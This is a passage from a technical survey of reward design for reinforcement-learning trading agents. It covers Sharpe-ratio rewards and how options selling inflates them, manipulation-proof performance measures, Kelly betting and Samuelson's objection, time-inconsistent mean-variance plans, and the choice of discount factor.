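In 1998, Moody and Saffell tested the differential Sharpe ratio on monthly data for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Their agent could be long or short the index or hold short-term government debt. It used 84 financial and economic inputs. They retrained it each year on the previous 20 years of data and charged it 0.5% for trading.

From 1970 to 1994, buying and holding the index had a Sharpe ratio of 0.34. A Q-learning system reached 0.63, and a policy-gradient system trained on the differential Sharpe ratio reached 0.83. Each system's position was the majority vote of several training runs. Much of their advantage over buying and holding came from avoiding a few large falls, including those of 1974 and 1987. A Sharpe ratio estimated from 25 years of returns has a standard error of about 0.2, so the gap between the two learning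 systems could be due to chance. It could also be due to their different algorithms and networks.

*Performance functions and reinforcement learning for trading systems and portfolios*, a companion paper that Moody and Saffell wrote with Wu and Liao in the same year, compares rewards more directly. In its controlled simulations, maximising the differential Sharpe ratio gave more consistent results than maximising profit.

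The differential Sharpe ratio only approximates the Sharpe ratio. Nägele and colleagues used their general method to optimise the exact ratio instead, on 11 sector indices of the S&P 500 between 2006 and 2021. They trained agents on five years of data at a time, used the next year to select the best one and tested it on the year after. The exact reward produced an average Sharpe ratio of 13.33 in training, against 10.51 for the differential reward, but 0.51 against 0.53 in the test years. Both agents had overfitted, and the exact reward only helped the agent fit the training years more closely.

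Sood and colleagues designed the experiment that Nägele and colleagues rebuilt. They compared an agent trained on the differential Sharpe ratio with standard mean-variance optimisation, which calculates the best portfolio from estimated returns and covariances. Averaged over ten test years, the agent had a Sharpe ratio of 1.17 and an annual return of 12.1%, against 0.68 and 6.5% for the standard method. However, the standard method had to estimate average returns from just 60 days of prices, and the experiment left out trading costs. Both methods had a worst drawdown of 33.0%. The rebuilt version, with the same kind of reward, had a test Sharpe ratio of 0.53, less than half the original agent's.

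Liu and Yang changed only the reward in their system. Their agent set monthly long and short positions in the 200 largest American companies, and they tested it on data from 2000 to 2020. They used two policy-gradient algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG).

| Reward | PPO: compound return | PPO: Sharpe ratio | DDPG: compound return | DDPG: Sharpe ratio |
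|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log return | 24.58% | 0.94 | 6.25% | 0.42 |
| Differential Sharpe | 6.29% | 0.41 | −0.89% | 0.03 |
| Differential downside | 22.62% | 0.85 | 8.23% | 0.62 |

The agents trained on the differential Sharpe ratio had the worst Sharpe ratios. Liu and Yang conclude that log return is always best, but in their own results the downside reward did better under DDPG. They suggest that log return works well because the agent's inputs are also a kind of return. Noise may also contribute, since ten years of monthly data contain only 120 returns from which to estimate the running averages.

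### Raising the Sharpe ratio by selling insurance

An agent can raise its Sharpe ratio without being able to predict prices. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) shows how to do this by selling options in exchange for a fee. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, so the seller gives up large gains. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell at a fixed price, so the seller must cover the buyer's losses in a crash.

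In one example, an index has an expected return of 15%, a volatility of 15% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.631, with interest at 5%. Selling 0.843 calls for each unit of the index raises the ratio to 0.731. Selling 0.77 calls with a strike price 12% above the current price and 2.58 puts with a strike price 12% below it instead raises the ratio to 0.743, close to the maximum of 0.748. The options are fairly priced, so the investor gains nothing of value. Once the index has fallen by 12%, each further dollar it loses costs the investor $3.58. A 30% fall would wipe out about three quarters of the portfolio.

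The true Sharpe ratio at least accounts for the crash, but one calculated from a few quiet years reflects only the steady fees. Goetzmann and colleagues cite press reports about a Dallas hedge fund that advertised an exceptional Sharpe ratio in 1998. The fund appears to have earned part of its returns by selling puts on American stock indices. The Art Institute of Chicago lost almost $43 million in it.

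A trading agent can do something similar without options by buying as prices fall and selling as they rise, which produces many small gains and an occasional large loss. If the training data contain no crash, nothing in the reward discourages this. Goetzmann and colleagues also found that a manager whose average return so far is negative can best raise the Sharpe ratio for the whole period by borrowing heavily. The differential Sharpe ratio creates the same incentive when A is below zero.

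A policy that ends in ruin can have a high Sharpe ratio. Suppose an investor gains 10% a month for 99 months and then loses everything. The average monthly return is still 8.9%, and the annualised Sharpe ratio is about 2.8. *Losing money with a high Sharpe ratio* (2011) proves that the ratio can be arbitrarily high in such cases, and that the Sortino ratio has the same problem. Both use the simple average of returns, which does not reflect that a 100% loss wipes out all earlier gains.

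### A measure that resists manipulation

*Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (Ingersoll and Welch, 2007) sets out the conditions a score must meet to resist manipulation, which Rácz (2019) explains in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*. The score must rise with every return, so that discarding gains never helps. It must be concave, meaning that each extra gain adds less than the one before, so that borrowing more or adding pointless risk doesn't help. It must treat each period separately, so that past results give no reason to change strategy. It must also take the form of a power function to be consistent with standard theories of market prices.

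Let gₜ be the portfolio's growth in a period divided by the growth of a risk-free investment, so that gₜ = 1.02 means about 2% more than the safe return. The score is

Θ = ln( average of gₜ^(1−κ) ) / [ (1 − κ)·Δt ]

where Δt is the length of a period in years, and κ is now relative risk aversion, which doesn't depend on the size of the account. The result reads as an annual return above the risk-free rate, adjusted for risk. For the portfolio that returns −1%, 2% or 20% in a year, with κ = 3 and a risk-free rate of zero, Θ is 5.7%. Throwing away everything above 5% lowers it to 1.9%, whereas the Sharpe ratio went up. With κ above 1, a single total loss makes Θ minus infinity.

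Θ also suits reinforcement learning because it treats each period separately, so each step's gₜ^(1−κ)/(1 − κ) can serve as a reward without tracking running averages. When returns are small, Θ is close to the average return minus κ/2 times the variance, the same trade-off as in the quadratic reward. Θ and the quadratic reward differ most in how they treat extreme returns, which the Sharpe ratio handles badly.

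The designer still has to choose κ. Rácz reports that researchers have used values from 2 to 4, which suit investors who would put from 175% down to 75% of their money in the market. The score also can't reflect a crash that hasn't happened yet. If an agent sells puts through two calm years, Θ will be positive but finite, whereas the Sharpe ratio can be infinite when every return is the same.

Rácz also describes a warning sign called the doubt ratio, roughly twice the average excess return divided by the variance of those returns, plus one. A very high value means the returns are suspiciously smooth. In a sample of 1,710 hedge funds, 34 had extreme values, and other statistical tests flagged about 80% of those 34. A designer could run the same check on a trained agent.

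### Composite rewards and their weights

Some designers combine several measures instead of choosing one. Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, propose

reward = w₁·(annualised return) − w₂·(downside deviation) + w₃·(return above a benchmark, divided by β) + w₄·(Treynor ratio)

The Treynor ratio is a portfolio's return above the risk-free rate divided by β, its sensitivity to market movements. Srivastava and colleagues argue that rewarding an agent on a single measure encourages reward hacking, and that combining several measures makes each one harder to exploit.

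The weights are hard to interpret because the terms have different scales. An annualised return might be 20% and the downside deviation of daily returns 1%. With equal weights, removing all downside risk would then raise the reward no more than one extra percentage point of annual return would. Srivastava and colleagues say that designers may rescale the terms, but the scale is then as arbitrary as the weights.

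Adding terms to the reward can also give the agent new ways to exploit it. Goetzmann and colleagues point out that anyone can inflate the Treynor ratio by reducing β. A portfolio that earns 16% above the risk-free rate has a Treynor ratio of 0.16 if β is 1 and 1.6 if β is 0.1. Srivastava and colleagues assume that β stays above a positive minimum, such as 0.3, but their agent can go short, which can bring β to zero or below. With a negative β, a profitable portfolio gets a negative Treynor ratio.

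The weights were chosen by training agents with many combinations and comparing their results on past data. This comparison requires a separate standard for which agent did best, and that standard is the real objective. Trying many combinations also makes it easier to overfit the backtest.

On Nvidia shares, Srivastava and colleagues' agent reached a peak profit of 42% with drawdowns of at most 8%. Rival strategies peaked at 38% and had drawdowns of up to 15%. But the researchers don't report the weights they used or compare the mixture with any of its parts, so it is unclear whether combining the measures helped. Extra penalties sometimes made results worse in Saidd's 11-part reward for currency trading, which suggests that combining measures may not help.

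A single penalty is easier to justify, because κ measures how much expected profit the investor would give up to reduce variance. A designer who is unsure of κ can train agents at several values and let the investor choose among the results. But a penalty only discourages risk, so no value of κ rules out a large loss the way a hard limit on positions can.

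## Utility of wealth and consistency of plans over time

The designer of an agent that invests for someone's retirement may score it only on final wealth. The designer must then decide how much better it is to end with $200,000 than with $100,000, which is partly a matter of taste.

### Staking everything or a fifth

Suppose a gambler can repeat an even-money bet indefinitely and wins it 60% of the time. Each dollar staked earns 20 cents on average. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of their wealth every time, each bet multiplies their expected wealth by 1 + 0.2f. Staking everything on every bet therefore maximises expected wealth.

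After ten such bets, expected wealth is 6.2 times the starting amount. But the gambler has money left only if they won all ten, which has a probability of 0.6% and leaves them with 1,024 times the starting amount. The probability of ruin approaches 100% as the number of bets increases.

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, proposed maximising the growth rate of wealth instead. After W wins and L losses, a gambler who started with V₀ has

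V = V₀ · (1 + f)^W · (1 − f)^L

Over many bets the share of wins settles at 60%, so log wealth grows per bet by

g(f) = 0.6·ln(1 + f) + 0.4·ln(1 − f)

This is also the expected change in log wealth from a single bet. It is highest at f = 0.2, where wealth grows by about 2% a bet. With 60 wins in 100 bets, a gambler who stakes 20% of their wealth each time turns $100 into about $749, while one who stakes 40% ends with about $78.

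Kelly used the logarithm of wealth because logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. With probability one, a gambler who follows Kelly's rule eventually gets ahead of anyone staking a different fixed fraction, and stays ahead. Kelly did not claim that people value money in proportion to its logarithm.

Kelly's argument depends on reinvesting. He imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, and concluded that this gambler should maximise expected profit. An agent that trades one share a day is in the same position. An agent that invests its whole portfolio and learns from log returns with γ = 1 follows Kelly's rule, whether or not its designer intended this.

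### Samuelson's objection

Economists usually describe attitudes to risk with a utility function, u, which gives the value of each level of wealth to the investor. The investor chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, meaning the highest average of u(W) over the possible levels of final wealth. A common family of utility functions is

u(W) = W^(1−κ) / (1 − κ)

where κ is relative risk aversion, and κ = 1 stands for log utility. Investors with these utilities stake the same fraction of their wealth whether they are rich or poor. For the 60% bet, the best fractions are:

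| κ | Best stake | Long-run growth per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | ruin |
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 20% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 7% | 1.1% |

In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), reprinted in a 2011 collection, the economist Paul Samuelson accepted that Kelly's rule is "virtually certain" to produce more wealth in a long sequence of bets. But he showed that for any κ other than 1, the rule is not optimal, or even a good approximation, however long the sequence. *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, a 1979 paper in the same collection, concedes that the log maximiser will very probably beat "me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk".

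Kelly's rule almost always wins, but an investor with κ = 2, whose utility is −1/W, finds it exactly as good as never betting, over any number of bets. Staking Kelly's 20% multiplies 1/W by 1/1.2 after a win and by 1/0.8 after a loss, and the average of these is 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1. The rare runs of heavy losses reduce expected utility by as much as the likely gains raise it.

*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2025) generalises this point by proving that a long-horizon investor with constant κ acts like a Kelly bettor who expects an untypical share of good outcomes. In the example, the investor with κ = 2 bets as a Kelly bettor would if the chance of winning were 55%, and the investor with κ = 0.5 bets as if it were 69%. Both investors know the true odds, but unlikely outcomes affect their utility so much that those outcomes determine the best stake.

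Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, defends Kelly's rule but grants that the objections are theoretically correct. Ziemba describes 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, with an average profit on each bet of 14% of the stake. Each run started with $1,000, and the median final amount was $17,269 with Kelly's stakes and $8,043 with stakes half as large. The money grew more than a hundredfold in 166 runs with Kelly's stakes and in one run with half stakes. But the worst run with Kelly's stakes ended with $18, compared with $145 for half stakes.

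Even people who care only about growth may disagree about risk. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* scores the same 60% bet by average log growth divided by its standard deviation, and concludes that the gambler shouldn't bet at all. Kelly's theorem is correct, but a designer can't use it to find the investor's κ. A designer who wants a κ other than 1 can reward the agent with the change in u(W) at each step and set γ = 1.

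### When the horizon doesn't matter

The best stakes in the table are the same for one bet as for a thousand. Each bet multiplies wealth by an independent factor, so the expected value of W^(1−κ) after many bets is a product of identical terms, one for each bet, and the stake that is best for one term is best for all of them.

Merton (1969), in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty*, proved the equivalent result for an investor who trades continuously and also spends money along the way, confirming a theorem that Paul Samuelson had proved for separate periods. With one risky asset and one safe asset, the best share of wealth to hold in the risky one is

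m / (κ·v)

where m is its expected annual return above the safe rate and v is the variance of its annual return. If m is 5%, volatility is 20% and κ is 2.5, the best share is one half. It stays at one half whether the investor has one year left or thirty. A long horizon is therefore no reason in itself to take more risk, and a myopic agent that maximises the expected utility of its next step's growth finds the best policy.

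The result requires constant relative risk aversion, returns that are independent over time, no trading costs, and an investor with no income from work. Campbell, Cocco and colleagues call these conditions "highly restrictive" and find the last one the most troubling.

### Predictable returns

If past returns help predict future ones, the best share to hold in stocks can depend on the horizon. Suppose the investor above buys stocks and holds them for two years. With independent returns, the two-year expected return above the safe rate is about 10% and the variance is 0.08, so the best share is still one half. If the two years' returns have a correlation of −0.25, so that a good year tends to follow a bad one, the variance falls to 0.06 and the best share rises to about two thirds. With a correlation of +0.25, the variance is 0.10 and the best share is 40%.

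Barberis (2000), in *Investing for the Long Run when Returns Are Predictable*, found enough predictability in stock returns to justify holding substantially more stocks over longer horizons. But the evidence was statistically weak, and Barberis warns that investors who ignore this uncertainty may hold far too much stock. An error in the estimated average return affects every year in the same direction, so it acts much like a positive correlation between yearly returns. Gil-Bazo, in *Investment Horizon Effects*, shows that predictability can either raise or lower the best share of stocks as the horizon lengthens.

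An investor who can rebalance may also have a reason to look ahead when returns are predictable. If stocks tend to do well after they fall, they are less risky for a long-term investor whose relative risk aversion, κ, is above 1, because losses coincide with better prospects. But if an agent maximises log wealth (κ = 1) and pays no trading costs, a myopic policy remains optimal even when returns are predictable. For other values of κ, the agent's state should include both the variables that predict returns and the time remaining.

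### Separating patience from risk aversion

Merton's investor maximises the discounted sum of utility from spending, where κ measures both dislike of risk and dislike of uneven spending from year to year. As a result, when expected returns improve, an investor with κ below 1 saves more, while one with κ above 1 spends more now. The formula can't represent an investor who is cautious about risk but happy to postpone spending for a better return.

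The economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin separated the two attitudes. In their formula, the value of a plan at time t is

Vₜ = [ (1 − γ)·Cₜ^s + γ·Mₜ^s ]^(1/s)

Mₜ = ( E[Vₜ₊₁^(1−κ)] )^(1/(1−κ))

where C is spending. M is the certain amount that the investor finds as good as the uncertain future, and it depends on κ. The first line then combines M with today's spending. Here γ measures patience, while s measures tolerance for uneven spending, which is complete at s = 1. Setting s = 1 − κ brings back the same preferences as Merton's sum.

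Suppose the investor spends 100 now and next year's value will be 50 or 150 with equal probability. With κ = 2, the uncertain future is worth M = 75. If γ = 0.9 and s = 1, the plan is worth 0.1·100 + 0.9·75 = 77.5. Under the ordinary sum, s = 1 would require κ = 0, so the risk would be ignored and the plan would be worth 100.

This distinction matters for an agent that manages an endowment and decides how much to pay out each year. If only final wealth counts, there is no spending to spread over time, and the formula gives the same choices as ordinary expected utility with the same κ.

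### A plan the agent would abandon

Economists call an objective time consistent if a plan that is best today is still best tomorrow. Expected utility and Epstein-Zin utility have this property, but the mean-variance objective for final wealth, E[W] − (κ/2)·Var[W], does not.

Suppose an agent can make the 60% bet twice, staking any number of dollars, with κ = 1/48 applied to dollars as in the quadratic penalty. For a single bet, the best stake is $10. For two bets, the best plan is to stake $10.42 first, then $8.33 after a win or $12.50 after a loss. But once the first bet is over, the agent faces a single bet and would stake $10 whether it had won or lost, instead of the planned $8.33 or $12.50.

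The reason is that the variance of final wealth has two parts:

Var[W] = E[ Var(W | first result) ] + Var( E[W | first result] )

Before the first bet, the agent can reduce the total by planning to stake less after a win and more after a loss, which brings the good and bad outcomes closer together. Once the agent knows the first result, the second part disappears and the agent no longer has a reason to vary its stake.

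The agent could commit to the first plan, or it could treat its later decisions as those of another player and choose the best first stake given what that player will do. Economists call the result of the second approach an equilibrium plan, because no later decision-maker has a reason to depart from it. If the agent does neither, it starts the first plan and then switches to another.

| | First stake | After a win | After a loss | Mean profit | Variance | Score |
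|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | 10.42 | 8.33 | 12.50 | 4.08 | 196 | 2.042 |
| Equilibrium | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 4.00 | 192 | 2.000 |
| Change plan | 10.42 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 4.08 | 200 | 1.998 |

Penalising the variance of each step's profit also leads to stakes of $10, because it omits the covariances.

The committed plan's advantage over the equilibrium plan grows with the horizon. Over 10 bets, the committed plan scores 12.1 and the equilibrium plan scores 10. Over 50 bets, they score 161 and 50. *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem* (2023) also finds that the gap widens with the horizon. Its equilibrium strategy depends on the date but not on wealth.

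The committed plan is harder to stick to. Over 50 bets, it starts with a stake of $74, and every loss raises the next stake by 20%. *Robust Equilibrium Strategy for Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (2023) treats it as a drawback that such a plan may later be suboptimal, and develops an equilibrium strategy instead. A trained agent can commit more easily than a person because its policy stays the same until someone retrains it. But its owner may well switch it off after a run of losses, when the plan requires larger stakes.

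### Learning the committed plan from market data

Ordinary Q-learning can't directly optimise the variance of final wealth W, because the Bellman equation doesn't hold for variance. A common solution is to treat variance as the smallest average squared distance between W and a fixed number θ. Cousin, Lelong and Picard (2023), in *Mean-variance dynamic portfolio allocation with transaction costs*, prove that maximising the average of W − κ(W − θ)² over the policy and θ is equivalent to maximising the average of W minus κ times its variance, even with trading costs. For any fixed θ, W − κ(W − θ)² is an ordinary reward given at the end. Their method requires a model of how prices move.

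Wang and Zhou first applied reinforcement learning to the continuous-time version of the problem in 2020, according to *A non-zero-sum game with reinforcement learning under mean-variance framework* (2025). *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection by Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Jia and Zhou, 2024) presents an algorithm that learns the committed plan without estimating average returns or volatilities. The investor sets a target for expected final wealth, and the algorithm looks for the policy that reaches it with the least variance.

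The policy invests in each stock in proportion to the gap between current wealth and a target. The committed plan for the 60% bet works the same way, staking 20% of the gap. After each training run, the algorithm adjusts these proportions. It also raises the target if final wealth fell short of the desired level and lowers it if wealth exceeded it. During training, the agent randomly varies its holdings because the learning method requires it. Huang and colleagues prove that this variation only adds risk in actual trading, so they remove it there.

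The algorithm was tested on 100 random draws of ten S&P 500 stocks. The agent trained on data from 1990 to 2000, then traded monthly until 2020 while continuing to learn. Its target return was 15% a year. The table shows average results after a 0.5% charge on trades.

| Strategy | Annual return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' agent | 11.8% | 0.514 | 62.3% |
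| Equal amounts in each stock | 10.0% | 0.465 | 58.8% |
| Lowest estimated variance | 8.4% | 0.471 | 50.2% |
| PPO | 3.3% | 0.185 | 46.0% |
| DDPG | 2.9% | 0.156 | 56.8% |

The learning agent improved most clearly on the traditional version of the same strategy, which estimates average returns and volatilities and then calculates the best plan from them. That version went bankrupt in 48 of the 100 draws, while the learning agent never did. The agent's advantage over holding equal amounts was much smaller and came with a larger drawdown.

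All the stocks had stayed listed from 1990 to 2020, which an investor in 2000 couldn't have known. This probably raised the returns of every strategy that chose among them. The 100 draws also cover the same 20 years, so they give little evidence of how the agent would do in a different period.

The experiment also tests commitment only over short periods. The agent plans one month ahead and starts a new plan every month, so it never has to stick to a plan through years of losses. Huang and colleagues prove that their algorithm's Sharpe ratio approaches the best possible one, but only in a model market where average returns and volatilities are constant and there are no trading costs.

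Other researchers have trained agents to find the equilibrium plan instead. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) tests its algorithm on two sources of inconsistent plans, the mean-variance problem and non-exponential discounting. The mean-variance test uses a model market whose equilibrium plan has a known formula, so the algorithm's answer can be checked, but the test does not show how well the plan would work with real prices.

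## The discount factor and how far ahead an agent looks

The discount factor γ is the setting that most directly controls how much weight an agent gives to future rewards. A trade can affect those rewards through trading costs, limited cash or inventory.

Suppose an agent has enough cash for only one of two trades. One earns 1 now and the other earns 1.5 in 20 steps. Waiting is better if

1.5·γ²⁰ > 1, or γ > (2/3)^(1/20) ≈ 0.98

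Neagu and colleagues tried two values of the discount factor γ, 0.95 and 0.99, when they tuned their Tesla and Bitcoin agents. Suppose an agent must choose between a trade that returns 1 now and a trade that returns 1.5 after 20 steps. If γ is 0.95, the later trade is worth 0.54 now, so the agent would take the immediate one. If γ is 0.99, the later trade is worth 1.23, so the agent would wait.

### Converting steps into days

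The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon. For γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps. The weights shrink gradually, so a reward 69 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one, and rewards beyond the first 100 steps still carry 37% of the total weight.

The effective horizon in real time depends on how long a step lasts. With γ = 0.99, it is about 100 minutes on minute data and 100 trading days, or nearly five months, on daily data. American stock exchanges open for 390 minutes a day, so a γ of 0.99 per minute amounts to 0.99³⁹⁰ ≈ 0.02 per day. A minute-by-minute agent would need γ ≈ 0.99997 to discount future rewards at the same rate as a daily agent with γ = 0.99.

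Most trading agents discount future rewards far more steeply than interest rates would. At 4% a year, the daily discount factor is 1.04^(−1/252) ≈ 0.99984, so a reward keeps 96% of its weight after a trading year of 252 days. With a daily γ of 0.99, it keeps only 8%, equivalent to an interest rate of about 1,160% a year. *Multi-Objective reward generalization* (Cornalba, Scassola and colleagues, 2022) warns against confusing the financial discount factor with the one used in reinforcement learning.

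| Daily γ | Effective horizon | Weight after 20 days | Weight after 252 days | Value of 1.5 in 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 days | 12% | about 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 20 days | 36% | 0.0002% | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 100 days | 82% | 8% | 1.23 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 days | 98% | 78% | 1.47 |
| 0.99984 | about 25 years | 99.7% | 96% | 1.50 |

γ can also be read as the probability that trading continues for one more step, as Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) explain in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*. An agent with a daily γ of 0.99 values the future as if trading had a 1% chance of ending each day. That could suit a strategy that may stop working at any time, but it is a strange assumption for a pension fund.

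### Why designers choose low values

Designers usually choose a low γ because returns are noisy, though some want a myopic agent for safety, and γ can also affect whether trading agents collude. Pigorsch and Schäfer (2021), in *High-Dimensional Stock Portfolio Trading with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that a financially reasonable γ for daily data is very close to 1, but they use 0.9. Their agent looks at one American stock at a time and decides each day whether to invest in it or keep the money for other stocks. When γ was too close to 1, the agent learned to choose the same action in every state. This problem, which they attribute to the uncertainty of distant returns, disappeared at 0.9.

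The discounted sum of profits becomes noisier as γ approaches 1. If daily profits are independent with a standard deviation of 1%, their discounted sum has a standard deviation of 1%/√(1−γ²), which is 2.3% at γ = 0.9 and 7.1% at γ = 0.99. Suppose today's choice changes the expected sum by 0.05%. To reduce the standard error to the size of that effect, the agent needs roughly 400 independent samples at γ = 0, 2,100 at γ = 0.9 and 20,000 at γ = 0.99, while ten years of daily prices contain about 2,500 days.

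A low γ also does little harm in Pigorsch and Schäfer's task. Today's action affects later rewards only through a fee of 0.01% to 0.1% for entering a position, so the agent needs to look ahead only far enough to judge whether a trade will earn back its fee.

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) gives a general explanation of why a horizon shorter than the true one can produce a better policy when an agent plans with a model estimated from data. An agent with a longer horizon relies more heavily on the model's predictions. More policies could therefore look best under some plausible model, which gives the agent more ways to fit noise.

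*POMRL* (2022) restates their result as a two-part limit on the loss from planning with the wrong γ. The first part covers the later rewards that the agent neglects, and equals the largest possible reward times the difference between the true and planning effective horizons. If the investor's true γ is 0.99 and the agent plans with 0.9, that difference is 100 − 10 = 90. The second part covers errors in the model, and it grows with the planning γ and shrinks with more data. With unlimited data, only the first part remains and the true γ is best, but with little data a lower γ may reduce the total. The best γ in the *POMRL* experiments rose as the agent received more data, which fits this pattern.

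This argument applies only partly to trading. It assumes that the rewards are known and only the changes from one state to the next are uncertain, so an agent with γ = 0 would have nothing to estimate. A trading agent with γ = 0 still has to estimate tomorrow's price change, which is very noisy. Lowering γ removes errors about the distant future but doesn't make that estimate more accurate.

Trading agents also see only part of what moves prices. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, find that a shorter horizon may help especially in such cases. A shorter horizon also seems to help when an agent learns from a fixed dataset, as trading agents do with past prices. In one experiment in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), lowering γ from 0.99 to about 0.95 worked well for an agent trained on a small dataset that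 included noisy examples. The best γ was higher when the algorithm had other strong safeguards against overfitting.

The best γ is therefore usually somewhere in the middle. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found a U-shaped trade-off from lowering γ for agents planning with a learned model. Making agents act at random more often produced much the same pattern, perhaps because random actions also make the distant future harder to predict and so less important.

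### Multi-step targets and λ

Two other settings also involve looking ahead, and they are easy to confuse with γ. Basic Q-learning uses one real reward and then relies on an estimate for everything later. An algorithm can instead use n real rewards before it turns to the estimate:

target = rₜ₊₁ + γ·rₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹·rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿ·V(sₜ₊ₙ)

Textbooks call this an n-step return. Many policy-gradient methods blend all values of n, using a parameter λ between 0 and 1. They first calculate the surprise at each step,

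δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ·V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

and then estimate how much better an action was than average, which is called its advantage:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλ·δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²·δₜ₊₂ + …

To measure what follows an action, the algorithm uses one real reward and V's estimate of the rest at λ = 0, and only real rewards at λ = 1. A higher λ therefore adds noise but depends less on the accuracy of V.

γ changes what the agent is trying to achieve, whereas n and λ change how it learns to achieve it. If V is exact for the current policy, every λ gives the same advantage on average. In the choice between 1 now and 1.5 in 20 steps, an agent with γ = 0.95 should take the 1 whatever the value of λ. An agent with γ = 0.99 should wait, but with λ = 0 it may take a long time to learn this, because the value of the later reward has to pass back through 20 estimates. Until then it will look impatient.

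Designers can set γ and λ independently. *Assessing Long-Term Electricity Market Design for Ambitious Decarbonization Targets* (2025), which simulates power companies as learning agents, uses γ = 1 with λ = 0.995. *Back to the Definition* (2026) varied each setting separately for language-model agents that receive a reward only at the end of a task. On an online shopping benchmark, the score rose from 76.3 at γ = 0.8 to 81.0 at γ = 0.99, though it did not rise at every step in between. The score showed no steady trend as λ changed, and was highest at λ = 0.8 and lowest at λ = 0.9.

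### How an episode ends

An episode is one run of training from start to finish. If it has a fixed length, γ can be 1, because a finite number of rewards has a finite sum. A γ of 1 makes sense for an agent that must sell its shares within an hour, since a dollar earned in the last minute is worth as much as one earned in the first.

The last step of an episode has no later steps, so its Q-learning target is the reward, r, without the usual estimate of later value. This is correct if trading really stops, for example because an option expires or the account is empty. But Pigorsch and Schäfer's episodes end where a stock's price history ends, and their algorithm still uses r alone.

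The agent then learns that nothing after the last day matters, so near the end it has no reason to enter a trade that takes weeks to earn back its fee. The distortion fades over roughly one effective horizon. At γ = 0.9 that is about ten days, which hardly matters over years of daily prices. It matters more in short episodes. Neagu and colleagues start each episode on a random day with at least 100 days left, and at γ = 0.99 an agent in an endless market would put 37% of its total weight on rewards more than 100 days away. A designer can avoid the problem by keeping the estimate of later value in the target when an episode ends only because the data have run out.

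Discounting can also distort the behaviour of an agent that chooses when its episode ends. In *Learning from Expert Factors*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to write formulas that predict stock returns over the next five days. The agent adds one symbol at a time, such as the closing price or a 20-day average, and may stop once the formula is complete. It receives a reward only at the end, based on how well its formulas' predictions correlate with actual returns.

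Each extra symbol delays the reward by one step. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for γ below 1, the agent prefers a formula of T symbols to one of T + 1 symbols whenever

r_T > γ·r_(T+1)

where r_T is the average reward for formulas of length T. If ten more symbols raise the correlation from 0.050 to 0.055, an agent with γ = 0.99 will leave them out, because 0.055 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.0497. Nobody wanted shorter formulas for their own sake, and writing a longer one takes no market time.

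Zhao and colleagues tested γ at 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.99 and 1 on the 300 stocks of a large Chinese index, with five random seeds. Two algorithms each did best at γ = 1. The comparison covers only the training period, and they don't report the lengths of the formulas, so the experiment doesn't directly confirm that early stopping caused the difference. *Learning to Explore* (2026) did measure length, but for language-model agents that gathered information before acting. The average number of steps grew as γ rose from 0.5 to 1, and near 1 the agents explored for too long.

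### Maximising the average reward

If trading has no end date and γ is 1, the cumulative reward can grow without limit. An agent can then maximise its long-run average reward per step, r̄. Zhao and colleagues explain how this relates to discounting by splitting the value of a state into

V(s) = r̄/(1−γ) + Ṽ(s) + error

The first term is the same for every state. Ṽ(s) is how much more or less than average the agent expects to earn if it starts from s. The error approaches zero as γ approaches 1. If an agent earns 0.05 a day on average, the first term is 5 at γ = 0.99 and 50 at γ = 0.999, while the differences between states may be well below 1. A neural network would have to learn a large constant accurately before it could tell good states from bad ones.

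Subtracting the average reward removes this constant. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of r̄ and updates

Ṽ(s) ← Ṽ(s) + α·[ r − r̄ + Ṽ(s′) − Ṽ(s) ]

Zhao and colleagues added this correction to their formula search, even though its episodes are finite, and training went worse without it. But on later data, the full system predicted returns about as well as the best rival method.

An agent that maximises average reward ignores any one-off gain or loss. If it can pay 1,000 once to earn an extra 0.02 a day forever, it will accept, because a single payment has no effect on an infinite average. An investor with a five-year horizon would earn back about 25 of that 1,000. An agent with γ = 0.99 values the same improvement at 0.02 × 100 = 2, so it would refuse to pay 10 for it, although the five-year investor should accept that price. Average reward therefore suits a strategy that runs for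 a very long time and has no large one-off costs.

An agent that maximises average reward may not need to plan infinitely far ahead. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (2026) proves, for a modified version of the problem, that the error from planning only H steps ahead shrinks geometrically as H grows.

### Hyperbolic discounting and changes of mind

With ordinary discounting, each further step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion. Fedus and colleagues cite evidence that people, monkeys, rats and pigeons instead discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of

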